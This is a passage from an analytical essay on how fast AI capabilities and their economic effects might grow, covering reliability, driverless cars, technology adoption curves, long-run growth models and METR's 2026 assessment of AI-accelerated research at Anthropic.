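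This arithmetic assumes that every mistake is final. An AI that notices and repairs nine of every ten mistakes turns 99 percent per step into 99.9, which is why programs with good automatic tests suit AI so well. The arithmetic also assumes that mistakes are random, and whether they are matters a great deal in practice. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of an AI agent that is 70 percent accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can use it for those, but if it might fail at any task, the company has to check everything.

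Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They also measured whether an agent handles small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell that it has failed, and whether its failures do lasting damage. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. This is good evidence that accuracy can improve without a matching gain in reliability, but percentage points are a poor measure of progress in the tail. A rise from 60 to 65 percent cuts failures by only an eighth, whereas a rise from 90 to 95 percent halves them.

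### Driverless cars

Driving is the best-known example of a task whose last part takes a long time to automate. In 2004, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007, six completed a 60-mile race through a mock town with traffic. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Many people thought only details remained, and in 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, but Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 without having opened one.

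The details took so long because the safety standard is high. People in the United States drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Even a fleet that had never killed anyone would have to drive about 240 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it had a lower death rate than human drivers. A car can drive very well on ordinary roads and still be unfit for sale because it mishandles situations that come up once in a million miles.

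Waymo now seems to be past that point on city streets. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, about ten times as many as in May 2024. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The technology took about fifteen years to get from the desert race to its first public service, and its use grew quickly once it was good enough.

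On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department called the repeated intrusions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second such halt of the year.

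Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but they had not been enough. Its cars could handle a freeway but had trouble when workers had partly closed it. The hard tasks that remain are made up of cases like this, each rare and easy for a person to understand, and fixing one case doesn't fix the next.

Even so, driving is close to a worst case for automation. A driver can't pause to think, undo a collision or ask a colleague to check a decision. Most office work allows time to think, reversible mistakes and review by others, and much of it is useful even when a person has to correct it. The analogy with driving fits surgery or running a power grid better than it fits writing software.

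### Work that nobody can score

AI might also improve unevenly because of how developers train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This works well when a computer can score the attempts, as with proofs or programs that have tests. It works less well for business plans, because experts disagree about which plans are good and results may take years. Developers then have little to train on, however much computing power they have.

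Recent results fit this account. Redwood Research reports that AI can often complete enormous software tasks if the result is easy to check, but that the tasks it can do with high reliability are much shorter. *A Bear Case*, a forum post from before the release of GPT-5, predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond tasks whose results are easy to check. It also argued that tricks such as having one AI grade another would give a single improvement of fixed size.

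Narayanan makes a similar argument about creativity, which he calls the epitome of a task nobody can verify. To try to test it, his group gave AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers had solved but whose solution they had not yet published. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answer, and the people who had spent months on the problem could judge the result. By September 2026, Narayanan was reporting that the agents had shown weaknesses in creativity and judgement, though he said developers might overcome these in the near future.

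One argument against a slow tail is that if AI can't do a task, a developer can pay enough people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run. The blogger theahura (2026) makes this argument in *AI is not a normal technology*. He has yet to hear why any human task should be beyond this method, and he thinks the burden of proof has moved to those who say one is. This seems right for ordinary competence, since an AI can imitate a good manager without having its work scored, and it can replace people without surpassing them. But recordings help less where human experts themselves learn slowly, and they can't show an AI how to be better than the people in them.

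The argument about hard-to-check tasks also gives little reason to doubt a software explosion. Speed and efficiency are easy to measure, and Narayanan accepts that AI could soon greatly improve its own speed and efficiency. If he is right about the rest, AI will probably become superhuman at tasks it can practise against a score and only decent at others. The size of the resulting slow tail depends on how often valuable work involves both kinds of task.

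Some tasks have limits that no amount of skill can remove. Narayanan's example is a precise weather forecast a year ahead, which chaos in the atmosphere makes impossible. Medicine is another example, since trials can need thousands of patients and take ten to fifteen years. He believes a surprising number of tasks are like weather forecasting and that people are already near the limit in them. However, he doesn't say how many, and the best human chess and Go players also once seemed close to perfect.

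### How new machines take over

Suppose AI can do a job well and cheaply. People still have to adopt it, and adoption tends to follow an S-curve of its own. In 1971, John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric published a formula for the share f of a market that a new technology has taken from an old one:

f/(1 − f) = e^(c(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of the new technology to the old, which grows by a constant percentage a year. The two are equal at date t₀. The constant c sets the speed, and the new technology's share takes about 4.4/c years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Fisher and Pry found that the formula fitted 17 cases well, but the speeds varied greatly. By this measure, detergent took about nine years to replace soap in the United States, while margarine took 56 to replace butter.

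Electric motors in factories were about midway between these. The shares below come from the horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory horsepower | Ratio of electric to other power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1904 | 12% | 0.13 |
| 1909 | 25% | 0.34 |
| 1914 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 1919 | 55% | 1.2 |
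| 1925 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 1929 | 82% | 4.7 |

The ratio grew by about 16 percent a year on average, somewhat faster at first and slower later. At that average rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 29 years. Devine (1983) puts the share at 78 percent in 1929 and calls the change perhaps the most rapid and complete of its kind in the use of energy. By 1929, 45 years had passed since a factory first used an electric motor.

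The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of slow adoption in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had power stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network's summary of his argument, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine at the same speed through belts and shafts, so owners stacked the floors around it. Replacing the engine with one large motor changed little. The big savings came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work, but few would tear down a good factory to do that.

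David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and attribute it to factories designed around electricity. Electrification is an odd precedent for a slow tail because its economic effects came late and then rather suddenly. Anyone who had judged the technology by its first thirty years would have underestimated it.

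### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. A better language model may appear every few months, but a hospital needs years to change how its staff work. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, and present this as the median outcome without giving it a probability.

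Early surveys showed that many people can adopt a technology while using it very little. Slides on the essay by Narayanan cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Far more people use it now, and for longer tasks, so these figures are better evidence of how adoption starts than of its current level.

Narayanan's main evidence comes from software, the field where AI has spread fastest. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. By the bottleneck formula, making that third instant would speed up the whole by a factor of only 1.5. He thinks the other two parts are growing as code becomes easier to produce.

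In most intellectual jobs, Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people can specify as a task. People would keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down, and their pace would limit the whole process. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet ship products only moderately faster. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of the company's work AI does at each of several levels of automation, which some readers took as a sign of an approaching explosion. Narayanan replied that handing a task to AI is different from automating it, that automating every task still leaves the process unautomated, and that even an automated process may not speed up progress.

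Narayanan's description is a good reason not to treat a count of automated tasks as a measure of speed, but it doesn't establish how much work remains for humans. If the work between tasks takes only 2 percent of people's time, automating the rest could make them up to fifty times as fast, and the description would still be accurate. Theahura's recordings could also capture some of the work between tasks, since much of it consists of messages, meetings and decisions that leave a record.

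### Where adoption is already fast

AI companies have adopted AI far more quickly than factories adopted motors. By mid-2026 Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The staff understand the technology, don't need a regulator's permission to use it on their own programs, and have no old machinery to replace. The tools have also improved quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI must reproduce the results of published research by rerunning its code. AI scored about 20 percent in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

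Slow adoption in hospitals, courts and factories is a good reason to expect a slow tail in AI's economic effects, but a weak reason to expect one in its abilities, because an intelligence explosion needs only a few companies to adopt AI. Narayanan partly grants this: he defends the "normal technology" view only if no discontinuity intervenes, and he names self-improving AI as a possible cause of one. But he thinks AI that improved itself in a laboratory would still face trials, regulations and customers outside it.

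However, Anthropic has hit its own bottleneck because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI can probably help by reviewing code too, but deciding whether to let it do so unsupervised is harder than establishing whether it can.

Slow adoption outside the AI companies might also end abruptly. Gwern Branwen's *'tech economics' directory* attributes slow automation to firms being built around people, which means they have to be redesigned before machines are of much use. Unused AI capability builds up in the meantime, and a crisis can bring it into use all at once. New firms can also start without the old design, as the builders of new factories did in the 1920s. A slow tail in adoption is most likely where newcomers can't easily compete, as in medicine, law and government.

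Some of the delay would be deliberate. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people regular chances to notice and correct what AI is doing. He wants regulators to focus on closed loops in which AI develops AI without people. OpenAI has written that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This kind of slow tail would last only as long as the leading companies and the governments that oversee them kept to that position, even though their rivals could abandon it.

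## What shape has world economic growth had?

Economists have estimated world output back to prehistory, which makes it by far the longest data series in this debate. Some see one accelerating curve in it, and others see a few long exponentials with sharp changes between them. People who look only at the United States since the nineteenth century see steady growth. Each reading leads to a different forecast for AI.

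### Kremer's accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the long acceleration with two assumptions. Every person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can then use, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. And, as Malthus argued, population grows until people are back at subsistence, so better technology soon means more people, not richer ones. Together these give

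growth rate of population = constant × population

which is the feedback equation with a power of 2. The figures below come from Kremer's table. Each growth rate is the average up to the next date for which he has an estimate.

| Year | World population | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 million | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
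| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

The population growth rate clearly rose with population until the 1960s, but the estimated strength of the relationship depends on the starting date. Between 5000 BC and 1960, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate only 60-fold, so the growth rate rose with roughly the 0.64 power of population. Starting in 10,000 BC gives a power of 0.92, close to Kremer's value of 1.

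Kremer also used a test that doesn't need ancient growth rates. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their farms and cities, then Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even bone needles. If size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 24. This result is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

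### Roodman's date for infinity

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied output instead of population and let the data determine the strength of the feedback. In his model, the growth rate of world output Y is roughly

s × Y^B

plus random shocks, which carry forward, so that a plague or an early invention changes everything after it. B is the feedback exponent minus 1, so without the shocks growth is singular whenever B is above 0. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data for 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, which makes each doubling about 32 percent shorter than the last.

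Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. This range covers uncertainty in the median, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Other versions of the output data give 2041 or 2060, and population data alone gives 2175. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could explode or collapse.

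In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed recently, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

Roodman's own checks also found two periods that his curve fits badly. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and used it to forecast 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. In the same exercise, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while all four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that lists successive doublings of world output, the fastest doubling took 15 years and ended in 1975. The next took 20 years.

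A smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 requires output to grow by about 6.5 percent in 2019 and 9 percent in 2026. Actual growth is about 3 percent a year.

If AI only restored the old feedback, with the same B, growth would take about 55 years to rise from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. An economic explosion in the next decade or two would require AI to do more than restore the old feedback.

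### Hanson's sequence of modes

Robin Hanson fitted the same kind of history with a few exponentials, which he calls growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at fixed intervals until a faster mode replaces it. The table gives the version he prefers in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
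| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

His model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola. But his model should fit better, because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three.

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never approached. Hanson's explanation in 2000 was that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode. If so, growth should have kept rising since then, but it hasn't. A simpler version of his model avoids this problem because its final doubling time is 15 years, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that he finds hard to interpret.

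Hanson also tested the models by using data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold and his preferred model predicted 22-fold, while the actual figure in his data was 37-fold. Both comparisons use a series by the economist Brad De Long, who, as Roodman notes, added an extra fourfold rise between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. That adjustment accounts for part of the industrial mode's apparent speed.

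For AI, this reading implies a sudden shift. Hanson wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum) that the transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry a few centuries, each less than the old economy's doubling time. If the next transition were as gradual as the industrial one, relative to the pace of growth, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend. Two years later it might have grown a million-fold. This would almost certainly be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

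Hanson expects the new doubling time to be between a week and a month. He starts with an economy that doubles every 15 years and assumes it will speed up by as much as in the earlier speed-ups, which he puts at 60- to 250-fold. But those figures give a doubling time of about three weeks to three months. The shorter times in his original paper, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, are based on a starting doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world has not reached.

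### Steady growth in the United States

Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. At that rate it doubles every 41 years. Railways, electricity, cars and computers all arrived in this period without a lasting change in the trend. If AI is like them, it will keep growth near this rate for the next few decades as older sources of growth run out.

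US output per person has grown steadily, but growth in total output has slowed considerably because population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. There is also no simple reason for output per person to grow at a constant rate, since in Charles Jones's research equation constant growth requires research effort to grow exponentially.

Even steady exponential growth may be too optimistic. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two models of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. It finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Percentage growth would then decline slowly, which is a kind of slow tail.

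### How good are the data?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that anyone knows how fast the world economy grew before modern times. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The archaeological data he considers most reliable are weak evidence against a smooth acceleration. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well.

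Modest errors in population estimates can change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down. By Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth appears to speed up. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth slows down. One database that Roodman uses gives a margin of error of 75 percent either way for AD 1, so an error of this size is quite possible.

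In a reply under Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 may be useless, but said that growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and that three exponentials fit this period badly. Roodman objected in the same discussion that Garfinkel mostly argues against a growth rate strictly proportional to output (B = 1), although any B above 0 takes output to infinity in finite time. Large errors in the data also make little difference to Roodman's own result. When he multiplied or divided the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the median date for reaching infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050.

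Growth has almost certainly sped up over the past ten thousand years, but the data can't show whether it did so smoothly. Roodman finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes. He adds that this wouldn't rule out an explosion, because a series of ever faster growth modes could also end in a singularity.

### What can two transitions show?

Hanson's forecast relies on two past transitions, or three if he counts the earlier change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human numbers. Even if the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the last two, the chance that it falls between them is only one in three, because each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one. With three past transitions, the chance that the next speed-up falls within their range is one in two.

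The evidence for when another transition might come is weaker still. By IEEE Spectrum's count, output doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. Hanson says this could mean that a transition is overdue. A comparison with the 16 doublings of animal brain size would put the next transition around 2075. The transitions also aren't independent, since industry needed the dense populations that farming had made possible.

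Kremer and Roodman use more data points, but all of them come from one planet's history, and the clearest acceleration is in a few recent centuries. This record supports the fairly modest conclusion that a growth rate can last for a very long time and then rise enormously. That gives people who expect 2 or 3 percent growth forever a good reason to be less confident. The record can't show when another such rise would happen or that AI will cause it. An argument that AI will cause one has to explain why growth stopped accelerating and how AI could restart the acceleration.

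### Could machines restore the old feedback?

Growth stopped accelerating around the time richer people began to have fewer children. In Kremer's model, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which produce more output. That loop broke once higher income no longer raised population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed in the richest countries. He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. AI could cause it by letting an economy produce more labour, as it already does with machines.

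A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let σ be the share of production that comes from inputs an economy can accumulate. If technology improves by 1 percent, output eventually rises by

1/(1 − σ) percent

because people invest part of the extra output in more of those inputs. In rich countries, about two-thirds of income goes to wages, as IEEE Spectrum notes. With human labour fixed, σ is therefore about 0.3, and output eventually rises by 1.4 percent. If machines can do all the work and only natural resources are fixed, with a share of 10 percent, σ is 0.9 and output rises by 10 percent.

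If research gets a constant share of output, growth accelerates when this figure is larger than β in Charles Jones's equation. Roodman derives a β of about 4 from Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States, well above 1.4 and well below 10. In this model, replacing human labour therefore makes growth explode instead of fading, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The change comes when σ passes 0.75, so machines would have to take over most work but not all of it.

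Hanson thinks growth could become very fast even without many new ideas. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he says that factories can usually double physical capital within weeks or months, but more capital is of little use without more workers. If factories could make substitutes for almost all workers, the whole economy might double every month or so. However, a factory can expand this quickly partly because it buys from existing mines, power stations and suppliers. An entire economy would have to expand those too, and some take years to build.

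In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against AI causing explosive growth. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

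### Nordhaus's tests

The calculation with σ assumes that people can substitute one input for another fairly easily. If they can't, the remaining human work limits how fast the economy can grow, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) also treats substitution as the key question. *Failed Singularity Model* (Hanson) describes a simulation in which labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same.

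The acceleration can be very gradual. If capital's effective quantity grew by only 10 percent a year, its share of income would take about 35 years to rise from a third to a half, and annual output growth would rise from about 3 percent to 5 percent over that time.

Nordhaus derived six signs that an economy approaching a singularity should show, and the data contradicted four of them. For example, productivity growth should speed up, but according to a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, it was slowing. According to the same summary, he concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

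These tests are good evidence that the economy of the early 2010s was not already accelerating in the way he modelled, but weaker evidence about AI that can replace few workers until it can suddenly replace most of them. Hanson pictures human tasks as land and the ability of machines as a rising sea, which may climb a slope for centuries and then cover a wide plateau within a few years. Until machines could do the tasks on that plateau, productivity and capital's share of income could look normal.

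## What do the data of 2024 to 2026 show?

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2024 and probably twice. The first speedup came with reasoning models in 2024 and appears on several public measures. The second began around October 2025 and is clearest at Anthropic, whose models have since improved about twice as fast as before. Both speedups are easiest to see on tasks that a computer can score, and much of the evidence about what caused the second is confidential.

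### Time horizons since 2024

METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow a little over threefold a year. It revised the test for 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, about twice as often as before.

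Part of this speed-up may come from the test itself. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and o1 had one of 46 minutes, so the best models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, just as the graph began to steepen. This effect can't explain the fast growth since then.

The latest estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the old trend. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software much too conservative. But the 95 percent interval for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of nearly 5 hours.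 At the old pace the horizon would have reached about 6 hours by then, and with growth of tenfold a year about 8. Both values are inside the interval, so this result alone can't show which trend was right.

The interval is so wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the models. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update showed that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

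### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve (including a single straight line, two separate lines, an exponential and a hyperbola) to the earlier results and compared how well each predicted the later ones.

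On the first three measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

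AI helping with AI research probably did not cause this first acceleration. The forum commenter Popst points out that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Developers had spent very little on this kind of training, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training compute to 50 percent multiplies it fiftyfold, but can do so only once. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

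### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's results for 2026 do not show that slowdown. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a METR study of how quickly the company was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

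METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

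The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Analysis of AECI since October 2025 | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, so it achieved in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. Most of the comparison period already included reasoning models, so this increase is in addition to the change in 2024.

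The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from choices such as how to model the spread of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

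### A jump or a faster trend?

In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a line of models above its Opus series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. But METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's documents, and made a single jump much less plausible.

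A jump followed by a smaller acceleration still fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user had Claude redraw METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio is 1.69 if faster growth begins ten weeks after Mythos became available inside the company, to allow time for its help to take effect. The distinction matters for the shape of takeoff because the gain from a steeper slope keeps growing, unlike the one-time gain from a jump.

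dprkay also noticed that recent Opus models have been improving by about 35 points a year and Mythos models by 27 to 29. The Opus line would soon overtake the Mythos line, so at least one of these rates can't last. Opus may be catching up by learning from Mythos's output.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

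One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

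Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but readers have to rely on its judgement for the question that matters most here.

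METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to exaggerate its progress, but it also had a reason to understate it, because AI doubling the pace of progress is a threshold in its own safety policy. In a public report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a doubling, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that those models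 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's figure to estimate this labour uplift. She had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

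Effective compute grows through more training compute and better software. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the whole acceleration has to come from software. If the two used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast as before for the overall growth rate to double. Cotra thinks the factor is probably 2.5 to 3, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. The growth rates given earlier, fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, would give a factor of about 3.5.

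She then accounts for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a fixed uplift would soon stop being enough to sustain it. In Charles Jones's research equation with an r of 1, research effort must grow ninefold a year for software to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. People and chips already supply threefold growth, so AI has to supply another factor of three each year. Under the square-root rule, the labour uplift must then grow ninefold a year, doubling about every four months. Cotra concludes from a rougher calculation that the uplift may now be about ten.

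An uplift of ten in this sense exceeds the gain from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined such an uplift as equal in usefulness to staff doing everything, including meetings and thinking, that many times as fast. It described even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely at that time.

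The staff's answer of 12 is close to Cotra's estimate but gives it little support, since people judge their own productivity badly. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on its starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4, then assuming the equal split, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast instead of three times, and the labour uplift needed at the start is only about 3.

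### The part played by research computing power

Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. Researchers who can program ten experiments in the time one used to take need more computing power to run them, so Anthropic had a strong reason to provide it.

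He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies researchers' output by K and the company also multiplies research compute by K, software progress rises by a factor of K. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of that rise comes from researchers' output and 45 percent from research compute. Applying these shares to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute.

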